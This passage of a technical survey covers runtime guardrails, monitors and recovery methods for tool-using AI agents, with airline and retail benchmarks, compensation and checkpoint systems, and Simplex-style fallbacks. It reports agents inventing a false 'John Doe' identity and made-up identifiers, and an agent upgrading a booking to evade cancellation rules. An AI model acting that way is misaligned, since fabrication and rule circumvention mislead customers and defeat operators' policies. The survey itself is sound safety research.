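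Allowing more turns did not help much either. In a separate test with GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, raising the limit from 15 turns to 30 increased success from 3.2% to 5.2%, and limits of up to 80 turns gave no further gain. However, the same model completed about 21% of these tasks in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues caution against comparing the two because the simulated customers behave randomly, but such a large gap makes it hard to trust either figure as an estimate of what the model can do.

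### Checks that raised task success

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) got a much better result by replacing the model's judgement with short programs. They used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's tools accept any well-formed call, including calls the airline's policy forbids, so when the agent cancels a booking it should have left alone, the tool reports no error. About 78% of the failures of GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper model they tested, were silent in this way.

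Four deterministic gates were added, each comparing a proposed call with the database. The gates block ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records the agent hasn't read. When a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

With five runs per task, the gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a replication with 15 new runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, as expected if the gates caused it. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with its estimated chance of completing a task five times out of five rising from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result has not been replicated, and the confidence interval for the gain runs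 from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly. A deterministic program with a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time the rule applies.

Two tasks show how much the outcome depends on what happens after a block. In one, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one in 16, because the gate checks the booking record, not the customer's claims. In the other, the agent repeatedly met the same refusal from the gate and failed all five runs.

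The gates didn't help with eight retail tasks, where successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37. The retail tools already reject most forbidden calls, so the gates had little left to catch, and an error in one gate blocked some corrected calls. Reddy and colleagues also wrote and tested the gates on the same airline tasks, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. They measured success by the final database and report no safe success rate, so a run could count as a success even if the agent skipped a required confirmation.

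### Planning the way around a block

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine a policy engine with a plan that the agent can return to after a refusal. Their system, Soteria, works as follows:

1. A language model translates the written policy and tool descriptions into formal rules, which people then check and correct. It also helps to write sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling a booking.
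2. For each request, the agent's model writes a plan that joins sub-plans and tool calls, with a condition on each branch.
3. A verification program called Dafny checks every path through the plan. It tests whether each call meets its tool's requirements, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether any path breaks a rule. If the plan fails, the model gets a diagnosis and up to eight retries. If it never passes, Soteria uses the best partly verified version.
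4. The agent carries out the task with a flowchart of the remaining steps in front of it. It can choose other actions, but a monitor checks each call against the rules and the history of the run.
5. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the rule it would have broken and uses the flowchart to find another step.

For example, a model might plan to look up a booking, confirm that the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it. The policy also requires a check that no flight on the booking has departed, so Dafny would reject this plan before any tool runs. If the agent later skipped the check, the monitor would block the cancellation and tell the agent to run the check first.

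He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon involving files, documents and terminals. They compared it with an agent that had no guardrail and with three systems that only check actions: NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model as the judge, and two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. The table gives the safe success rate of the best of these four, followed by Soteria's.

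| Model | Airline: best baseline → Soteria | Retail: best baseline → Soteria | Toolathlon: best baseline → Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

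Soteria's average is about 47%, compared with 27% for the best baselines, and it had no violations. But the monitor enforces the same rules the researchers used to count violations, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results, so the absence of violations is less impressive than it sounds.

Among the baselines, the agent without a guardrail had the best safe success rate, or tied for it, in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Ordinary checks often prevented violations without increasing the number of tasks completed safely. On Toolathlon, for example, AgentSpec kept 93% of GPT-5.4-mini's runs free of violations, but the agent completed none of the tasks safely.

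Soteria's components were most useful together. On airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with a verified plan but no monitor completed 62% of tasks, 38% of them safely. Adding the monitor left overall success at 62% and made every success safe. With the same model, AgentSpec, which blocks calls but offers no plan, safely completed only 36% of tasks. He and colleagues did not test Soteria's monitor without the plan, so AgentSpec is the nearest comparison.

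Part of the improvement was unrelated to blocked actions. In retail tasks that required a database change, the unguarded Opus 4.6 made it only 57% of the time. In one case, it made 11 tool calls, found everything it needed for an exchange, and then passed the customer to a human. Soteria's plan specified which change to make and when, so the rise from 46.5% to 90.4% probably came as much from better instructions as from safer recovery.

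Soteria's advantage also varies in size. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and allowed only three planning retries, Soteria's safe success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. On Toolathlon, Soteria reduced Opus 4.6's overall completion rate from 30.2% to 18.6%, although all the remaining completions were safe. Airline tasks cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as with the unguarded agent, because Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan and cost less than with the unguarded agent.

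### Why the results differ

The most important difference is probably whether the violation helped or hindered the agent in completing the task. In many of the cancellation tasks that Reddy and colleagues studied, the correct outcome was presumably to leave the booking alone. Once the gate refused the cancellation, the database was already right and the agent only had to avoid other mistakes. The agent that invented "John Doe" used the false identity to make the correct address change. If a program had blocked that step, the agent would have had to persuade a reluctant customer to share real details. In the formula above, the cancellations are mostly among the v failed runs, with a high q, and the invented identities are among the u unsafe successes, with a low r.

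The agent also needs something useful to do next. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), explaining each refusal raised the share of denied actions that agents recovered from, but only from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. An explanation is more useful when the agent can act on it, as with Soteria's missing flight check. In a database task described in *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), blocking an unsafe step left the task unfinished, but the agent completed it safely when given a prepared alternative with restricted, read-only access.

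When a call would break a rule, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) makes the model back up and generate a different one instead of returning a refusal. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Stronger models probably recover more often, but model strength can't explain everything, because GPT-4o-mini was weak without the gates and still gained 12 points from them. The studies also define violations differently. Sah and colleagues count a run as unsafe if it contains one made-up identifier, while He and colleagues count breaches of their 98 formal rules. Soteria's 60% and the verifier's 5% therefore measure different things, and the real gap could be much smaller or larger.

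### Permitted actions that add up to a failure

Checking each action perfectly cannot guarantee that the whole task is safe, because some failures come from how actions combine. In one of the airline runs that He and colleagues describe, a customer wanted to cancel two bookings. The unguarded agent upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The policy allows agents to upgrade bookings and to cancel business-class ones, but not to upgrade a booking to get around the cancellation rules. Soteria's monitor would have blocked this cancellation, but only because the agent had also skipped the check for departed flights. If the agent had looked up the booking again after the upgrade and run that check, Soteria's two cancellation rules would have accepted the cancellation. Preventing the workaround would require a rule about the sequence of actions.

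Other failures, like the missing confirmation email, happen because the agent never takes a required action, so the monitor has nothing to block. Toolathlon's rules, for example, require an agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria can catch a plan that omits this step, because Dafny checks that the step appears on every path to completion. If the agent departs from the plan, the monitor detects the missing step only at the end of the task.

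A refusal can also make an agent stop with a task half done. If the airline agent books the new seat and then gives up when the charge is refused, the passenger has two seats, although every action the agent took was permitted. Soteria's verifier tests its rules at every point where a plan can end, including those where the agent turns down the request. The airline could therefore add a rule that no plan may end with an unpaid seat, and the planner would have to include a way to handle a refused charge before the agent booked anything.

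## Recovering from a failed step

Even a verified plan can fail halfway if a service goes down or a seat sells out between steps. The agent then has to continue from a state that its earlier actions have already changed. It can retry the step, replan the rest of the task, restore a checkpoint (a saved state it can restart from), or compensate (take a new action that offsets an earlier one). Each option is sound only under certain conditions.

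| Response | What happens | When it is sound | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | The harness sends the same call again | The cause was temporary, and the first call either did nothing or has no further effect when repeated | The flight search times out |
| Replan | The model writes new steps from the current state | The model knows what went wrong and drops the belief that caused it | The 18:10 flight sells out |
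| Restore | The harness returns the agent's memory and files to a checkpoint | The checkpoint covers everything that the failed steps changed | A script garbles the agent's draft itinerary |
| Compensate | The harness or the agent offsets an earlier action | An offsetting action exists, the agent is authorized to take it, and nobody has relied on the earlier action since | The agent has charged for a seat that it then fails to book |

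Retrying after a timeout is risky. If a payment service doesn't answer, it may never have received the request, or it may have charged the card but its reply was lost. Wang and colleagues report that in UndoBench, a benchmark for recovery, retrying without checking after a lost reply duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. A safer harness checks with the payment service whether the charge exists before retrying.

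Replanning fails when the model changes its next action but keeps the mistaken belief behind the last one. An agent that wrongly believes it has contacted a colleague can keep making new plans for what to do while it waits for a reply, without ever contacting them.

### Why ordinary fault tolerance falls short

Wang and colleagues give three reasons why established methods for making ordinary software survive crashes don't carry over directly to agents: the model rewrites its requests, stored state can be intact but false, and restoring it doesn't undo effects on outside services.

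Ordinary programs make retries safe with an idempotency key, a label that the program attaches to a request. The service stores the label with the result, and if the same label arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the action. This only works if the program sends the same label each time, but an agent that returns to a checkpoint writes its request again and may produce a different label. Setting the model to always choose the most probable next word doesn't fully solve this, because rounding in graphics processors can differ between runs and change the output.

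*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent repeats a payment after a restore to an earlier checkpoint, using a coding agent and a simulated bank that detected duplicates by reference number. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. The researchers had placed each checkpoint just before the payment, so the test shows how easily a restore can cause a duplicate payment, but not how often this happens in practice.

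The harness can avoid this problem by creating the key itself from facts that stay the same, such as the case number, the quote and the word "charge". Two differently worded requests then carry the same key. Wang and colleagues cite the LIMBO benchmark, in which a key on every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. But the key must change when the airline intends a second charge, for example after refunding a wrong one. Otherwise, the service returns the old receipt and takes no money.

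Restoring a checkpoint also brings back every belief the agent held at the time, including those that have since become false. The agent may believe the 18:10 still has seats because it had seats ten minutes earlier. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, notes that stale memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired. After a restore, the harness should therefore make the agent look up outside facts again before acting on them.

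Effects on outside services are the hardest to handle. A restore can return the agent's files to an earlier state, but a bank will still have its record of any payment the agent made. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of problems with tool side effects in all of them, mostly repeated calls. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

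### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed a way to live with such effects in 1987, for database transactions that last a long time. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing, which can slow everyone else down if the transaction runs for hours. A saga divides the work into shorter transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately and has a compensating transaction, C₁ to Cₙ. If every step succeeds, the system runs T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. If the step after Tⱼ fails, it runs

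T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

so that it compensates the most recent step first.

Undoing a step does not fully restore the original situation, because other people can see the intermediate states and act on them. If an agent books the last seat on the 18:10 flight and releases it an hour later, the airline may already have turned away another customer.

In an ordinary saga, programmers know the steps in advance and write compensations for them. A step-by-step agent chooses its actions as it goes, so programmers can't write its recovery sequence beforehand.

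### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, presented in May 2026, instead build the recovery sequence from a log of what the agent did. Their system sits between the agent and its tools and works as follows:

1. It records each tool call in a persistent log, then marks the call as completed or failed.
2. If a call fails, it uses error codes and a language model to judge whether the error is temporary. If so, it sends the recorded call again, with pauses between attempts.
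3. If retrying doesn't work, it asks a model to find another tool that could do the same job and tries that.
4. If no alternative works, it rebuilds a graph of the agent's actions from the log and compensates them in dependency order. An action that relied on another gets its compensation first. For the airline, the refund comes before the release of the seat, because the agent made the charge for that seat.
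5. It adds a report of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context, and the agent decides what to do next.

To compensate an action, the system must identify which tool reverses it and what information that tool requires. Cancelling a flight, for instance, requires the confirmation number from the booking. Developers can supply these details when they set up the agent, or the tool's author can include them in its description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to identify them.

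Perera and colleagues call this recovery deterministic, a term that fits the rollback better than the steps around it, because a model may decide whether an error is temporary, which alternative to try, and which tool reverses another tool's action. The published algorithm also doesn't check whether a timed-out call took effect, so a retry is safe only if the tool ignores duplicate calls.

RAC's riskiest assumption is that any tool it can't find a compensator for has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default so that harmless operations, such as printing a line of text, wouldn't cause errors. But an email tool has no compensator either, so RAC would roll back the booking, leave the confirmation email in the passenger's inbox, and not count the email as something it had failed to undo.

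### Testing Robust Agent Compensation

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary step-by-step agent, the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, and SagaLLM, in which a model plans the workflow and its compensations in advance. They ran each problem three times, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 82% for the ordinary agent. These rates are far above the 61% that Reddy and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 on the same tasks, so the scoring was probably more lenient. An agent that declined a task counted as successful if it left no side effects. On the telecom tasks, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of runs by this measure but completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC succeeded in 99% and completed 99%. RAC took 58 seconds per telecom task and SagaLLM 32, although the text describes RAC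 as faster.

The team also used five problems from REALM-Bench, a set of planning and scheduling tasks. The descriptions of these problems mention the possible failures. The ordinary agent solved all five in every run, so RAC could not improve the success rate. For one of the problems, one table lists three RAC successes out of three, but a later table lists one.

The more useful test used three new problems with failures the prompt didn't mention. The table gives successes out of three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4.

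| Problem | Ordinary agent | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did best overall, but on the machine problems, an agent using the stronger GPT-5.4 matched it with only a recovery prompt. The flight problem tests compensation most directly, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. RAC managed this in two of six runs, and in none with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues attribute the poorer results with GPT-5.4 to hallucination and say that firm conclusions will need more runs.

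The experiments are more convincing about the drawbacks of planning everything in advance. When the team ran SagaLLM on the permanent-breakdown problem without its limits, it replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. However, the team had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so their changes may have caused some of this behaviour.

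### When the charge succeeds and the cancellation fails

Suppose the airline agent has verified the passenger's identity, booked her a seat on the 18:10 flight and charged her 60 dollars. It then tries to cancel her old seat, and the booking system returns an error. Whether the agent can undo each completed step depends on the kind of action it was.

We can sort actions into four classes. A read-only action changes nothing outside the agent. A restorable action changes only what a checkpoint covers, such as files in the agent's workspace. A compensable action affects the outside world but has a reliable offsetting action. An irreversible action also affects the outside world but has no reliable offsetting action.

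| Step | Compensator | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | None needed | Read-only |
| Book the 18:10 | Release the new seat | Compensable |
| Charge 60 dollars | Refund 60 dollars | Compensable |
| Cancel the old seat | **None** | Irreversible |
| Send the confirmation email | **None** | Irreversible |

Rebooking the old seat wouldn't be a reliable compensator, because another passenger may have taken it and the agent is authorized to book only one seat. The agent can send a correction after a wrong email, but the passenger may already have told someone to meet her at the airport.

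A step's class can also change over time. If the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, the new booking is compensable during that period but may not be afterward. Even a refund doesn't fully undo a charge, since both stay on the passenger's statement and the money may take days to arrive.

The agent should take irreversible steps as late as the task allows. A model might draft the order "verify, book, email, cancel, charge", perhaps because charging last seems considerate. If the card is then declined, the passenger has lost her old seat and has an email confirming a flight she hasn't paid for. Sorting the steps by class gives "verify, book, charge, cancel, email". If the card is declined in this order, the agent only has to release the new seat, and it sends the email only after every other step has succeeded.

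This order makes the failed cancellation manageable. The harness first looks up the old booking. If the booking is gone, the cancellation worked and only the reply was lost, so the agent can send the email. If the booking is still there and the error looks temporary, the harness can repeat the call, because cancelling the same booking twice has no further effect.

If the system refuses permanently, perhaps because the passenger has already checked in, RAC would look for an alternative tool and then roll everything back. She would get her money back and keep her old flight. That state is consistent, but it undoes what she asked for, and the 18:10 may sell out before anyone can book it again. Rolling back is therefore not always the safest result. Here it is probably better to leave her with the new seat she has paid for and ask staff to remove the old booking.

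### How a restore can charge the card twice

Now suppose that the harness responds to the failed cancellation by restoring a checkpoint from just after the booking.

1. The payment service has already recorded a charge of 60 dollars, under a reference number that the model made up.
2. The restore returns the agent's memory to the moment before the charge. The payment service's records don't change.
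3. The agent finds a booked seat and no payment in its memory, so it proposes a charge of 60 dollars with a new reference number.
4. The payment service finds no match and accepts the charge. The passenger has now paid 120 dollars.

The `already_charged(quote)` condition in the airline's charging rule would prevent this, but only if the policy engine gets that fact from the payment service or from a log that the restore does not overwrite. If the harness keeps the engine's history in the same checkpoint as the agent's memory, the restore erases both.

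An agent that returns to an earlier state after a failed step may hold an approval that it has already used, with no memory of using it. The service that accepts approvals should therefore record which ones have been used, because checking that an approval is genuine doesn't show whether the agent has already used it.

### Four remedies

ACRFence is a proposed design that keeps a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the call has the same intent as an earlier one, the system returns the recorded result instead of running the call again. If the intent differs, the system blocks the call and requires the agent to start an explicitly separate branch, called a fork. The agent also gets a warning before it tries to reuse a spent approval.

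In the airline case, repeating the charge would return the old receipt, and the agent could go back to cancelling the seat. A fork is less helpful, because a new branch would let the agent charge 100 dollars for the 19:40 instead, but somebody would still have to refund the first 60 dollars. Zheng and colleagues haven't evaluated an implementation, and they acknowledge that the model comparing the calls could make mistakes or be fooled. An ordinary program could compare the card, quote and amount more reliably, although developers would have to specify the important fields for every tool.

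*Resume Means Resume* (2026) uses a machine-checked model to define correct behaviour after an interruption, tests five frameworks and three storage systems against that definition, and adds a repair where the framework saves its checkpoints.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed AgentRewind for engineering tasks. It saves the agent's context and workspace files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. The harness restores the context and files, then adds the note.

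On MettleBench, the team's own set of 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. In one task, an agent repaired a software library, then ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files. It rewound to just before that command, kept the repairs, recovered the files and finished the task. An agent that carried on without rewinding recreated the files incorrectly, and one that restarted the task lost its repairs each time.

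Removing parts of AgentRewind shows why the context and file checkpoints have to match. When the system restored the context but left the files as they were, success fell to 43.9%, worse than not rewinding at all. When it restored the files but kept the old context, success was 65.9%. Restoring an agent's memory but not its bank account would leave it in much the same position as restoring the context without the files.

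MettleBench probably favours rewinding, since many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. It also gives the agent feedback after each submission on which requirement failed, which few real tasks do. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so it would neither refund the passenger nor prevent a second charge. The agent's note might mention the first charge, but the agent could still ignore it.

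*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the checkpoint to outside services by recording compensations, which are actions that undo earlier changes. It routes every call that changes a remote service through a proxy. For a database, the proxy copies the affected rows, makes the change and records which rows it touched, all in one transaction. To return to an earlier point, Planarian applies the compensations in reverse order and then restores the local files and running programs. If it can't provide a compensation for a call, it refuses the call before it runs.

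The recording adds only 1% to 3% to completion time on system and database administration tasks. The most striking result, a 15-fold higher score in a Mario platform game, is weak evidence about business tasks, because losing a life in a game has no lasting effect. The prototype supports only database operations, so each additional service needs its own compensation code.

Planarian's refusal rule is the safer opposite of RAC's assumption, but it would stop the airline task completely, since nothing can compensate the confirmation email. The airline could instead require explicit authorization for each irreversible action. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists escalation to a person among six responses that should be available besides allowing and denying an action. In the notation of the charging rule, the airline might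 write:

```
on      cancel(old_booking)
allow   if confirmed(passenger, old_booking, new_booking)
        and ticketed(new_booking)
        and paid(new_booking)
else    hold for a person
```

The confirmation would name the old flight and warn the passenger that she may not get the seat back. Any tool without a known compensator would count as irreversible until a developer marked it as harmless. Developers could easily classify the airline's nine authorized actions this way, but doing so would be impractical for a coding agent that can run thousands of commands.

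The remedies would treat the same restore quite differently:

| Remedy | Draft itinerary in the workspace | The 60-dollar charge | The confirmation email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect log (ACRFence) | Depends on the checkpoint system | Stays, and a repeat returns the old receipt | Stays, and the agent doesn't send a second one |
| Aligned checkpoints (AgentRewind) | Returns to its earlier version | Stays, and the agent may repeat it | Stays, and the agent may repeat it |
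| Recorded compensations (Planarian) | Returns to its earlier version | Refunded if a developer has written the compensation, otherwise refused at the start | Refused at the start |
| Explicit authorization | Unaffected | Unaffected, because a refund exists | Goes out only after every earlier step has succeeded |

A designer can combine these methods. The airline might use checkpoints for the agent's files, compensations for the booking and the charge, an effect log to prevent repeats, and authorization for the cancellation and the email. Even then, restoring a checkpoint can't repair a bad plan the agent made before it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs.

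### When compensation fails

A compensation is another tool call, so it can time out, be blocked by a policy rule or fail permanently. Like the original action, it needs an idempotency key, because retrying it could otherwise issue a second refund. It also has to be on the agent's list of authorized actions, as the airline's refund is, because an agent that is allowed to charge but not to refund couldn't reverse a charge.

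In RAC's published algorithm, a failed compensation ends the rollback and returns an error, which the system logs and sends to the user. A better rollback would stop only the compensations that depend on the failed one. If the airline's refund fails, the agent should keep the new seat, because releasing it would leave the passenger paying for nothing. But if the agent had also reserved a hotel room that nobody had paid for, it would have no reason to keep the room while the refund is pending.

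The harness should then record exactly what remains, such as "charge of 60 dollars, refund requested twice, no answer", in a place that a restore can't erase. Ding and colleagues argue that such outside commitments should stay traceable to the internal state that authorized them. Without that record, the staff member who takes over would have to work out what the agent had done from bank and booking records.

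### When several agents share a record

Compensation becomes riskier when other agents or people can change the same records. Suppose the agent books the 18:10, and a clerk then adds a wheelchair request to the new booking. If the agent rolls back by restoring the old version of the record, it also deletes the clerk's request. Planarian's consistency guarantee assumes nobody else affects the part of the service the agent can read and change. That is reasonable for a private test database, but an airline's booking system has thousands of users.

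One safeguard is a version number that changes whenever anyone edits the record. The harness stores the new number after the agent edits the record, and the booking system accepts a compensating change only if the number is still the same. Otherwise, a person or the agent has to look at what has changed. The system must check the number and apply the compensating change in a single operation, or someone could edit the record in between.

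Agents that explore alternatives in parallel need separate copies of whatever they change. Planarian can copy local files and programs for each branch, but it blocks a new branch from using a remote service that supports only compensation. Without this block, two branches that booked different flights for the same passenger would both take real seats, and undoing one could disturb the other.

Two agents can also both charge for the same quote without either repeating a call. If each harness creates its idempotency keys from its own run number, the payment service processes the charges as unrelated requests. If the keys were instead based on the passenger's case and the quote, they would match, and the second agent would receive the first agent's receipt.

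## Handing over to a fallback system or a person

Sometimes an agent can't finish a task safely and has to give up control. Its retries and compensations may have failed, or it may have no permitted action left. It can then hand over to a person or to a fallback system, a simpler and better understood controller or procedure. Both need time to act, so the handover has to happen while they can still prevent the harm. Control engineers have a precise way to calculate the latest time at which it can happen.

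### The Simplex architecture

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller runs the system most of the time, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state where that controller could no longer keep it safe.

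*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the items, without adding or deleting any, and then check whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The combination sorts correctly whatever is wrong with the fast program. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the 747's older, simpler control laws.

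Sorting is an easy case because a program can check the result before anyone uses it. Often nobody can tell in advance whether a flight command is right, so Simplex uses the weaker test of whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command.

The test depends on the distinction between admissible and recoverable states in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint now, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that point on. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but that state is not recoverable.

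That example comes from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). Runtime assurance is the general name for mechanisms that override an unverified controller when safety requires it. The unverified controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16, and the aircraft went into a dive. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover. The aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

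Let x be the current state, u the command that the capable controller proposes, and R the set of recoverable states. If F(x, u) is the predicted state at the next check, the switching condition is

allow u if F(x, u) is in R; otherwise, switch to the simple controller.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and the simple controller can do only one thing, which is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop. If d is the distance to the wall and m a safety margin, the state counts as recoverable when

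d ≥ v²/10 + m

The car is 45 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second. The monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, and the margin is zero for now.

- If the capable controller proposes to hold its speed, the car will be 41 metres from the wall at the next check and will need 40 metres to stop. The monitor allows the command.
- If it proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car will be 40.96 metres away at 20.4 metres per second, and will need 41.62 metres. The monitor refuses the command and brakes immediately, and the car stops 5 metres from the wall.

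If the monitor allowed the second command, a crash would become unavoidable with the wall still 41 metres away. The monitor must therefore switch before the system reaches the edge of the admissible region. As Foo points out in slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, nobody can prevent a collision by trying to stop a car just before it hits the wall.

Real brakes vary and sensors have errors, so engineers add a margin. The table ignores the 0.2 seconds between checks.

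| Margin | Distance from the wall at which braking starts, at 20 m/s | Highest permitted speed 12 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 40 m | 11.0 m/s |
| 2 m | 42 m | 10.0 m/s |
| 10 m | 50 m | 4.5 m/s |

A 10-metre margin makes the car drive very slowly over the last stretch, and if it has to unload 8 metres from the wall, it can't do the job. Pessimistic assumptions about the brakes have the same effect. If engineers plan for a wet road on which the brakes are half as strong, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second doubles to 80 metres.

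For more complicated systems, finding R is the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that how engineers characterize the recoverable region constrains the switching rule. If they can prove safety for only a small part of the region, the monitor has to interrupt the capable controller in many states that the simple controller could have handled.

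The developers of Auto GCAS chose its margin using a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. They concluded that an automatic recovery wouldn't bother pilots if it began in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and the requirements ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Developers of AI agents who disable an over-strict policy engine do so for a similar reason.

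The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. If it returns control as soon as the state is recoverable, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched systems, which keep the simple controller in control until a separate release condition is met. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) bases that condition on the average time between switches. Eslami and Yu's stability budget limits an adaptive agent by the same quantity.

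All of this assumes that the monitor and the simple controller keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design guards only against faults in the capable controller, so an operating system crash can remove the protection. Sha requires that the unverified component cannot corrupt or delay the simple one. A software agent's fallback should therefore have its own login and run on a separate machine, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

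### Agents that recover industrial plants

Process plants have conventional fallbacks for the faults that engineers foresaw. Operators handle the others by reading alarms, diagrams and procedures and working out what to do. Researchers at Imperial College London and Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg have given part of that work to language models, in a loop with six steps:

1. Detect: ordinary software compares sensor readings with their normal ranges and reports a fault.
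2. Propose: a model chooses an operating state to aim for, then the valves, pumps or setpoints to change. A setpoint is the value that a conventional controller tries to maintain. The prompt includes an extract from a database of the plant's equipment, limits and permitted transitions.
3. Simulate: a digital twin, which is a computer model of the plant, runs the proposal from the current faulty state.
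4. Validate: a program checks the simulated outcome against the plant's limits and safety interlocks.
5. Ask again: if the proposal fails, the model receives the reason and tries again.
6. Hand over: when the attempt budget runs out, an engineered fallback or a human operator takes control.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) requires that the model never hold execution authority. Conventional controllers run the plant throughout, and a proposal takes effect only after the validator accepts it. In Simplex, by contrast, the capable controller acts until the monitor stops it. The main danger in the tutorial's design is delay, because the fault may get worse while the model searches for an acceptable proposal.

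Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, first tested the loop on abstract state machines with 4 to 25 states. The model had to find a permitted path from a faulty state to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found one within five further attempts, in under five seconds on average. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters found one for only 30% of the largest machines, and often repeated paths that its prompt had ruled out. The test shows how well models respond to feedback, but it gives little reason to use a language model for this task, since an ordinary search algorithm would solve it perfectly and almost instantly.

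In their second test, the model had to keep the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters constant while a fan cooled one of them. On the physical heaters, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller, the standard type in industry. In simulation, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21. The abstract describes the performance as similar to PID, which seems to overstate it, since the model's error in simulation was nearly three times as large.

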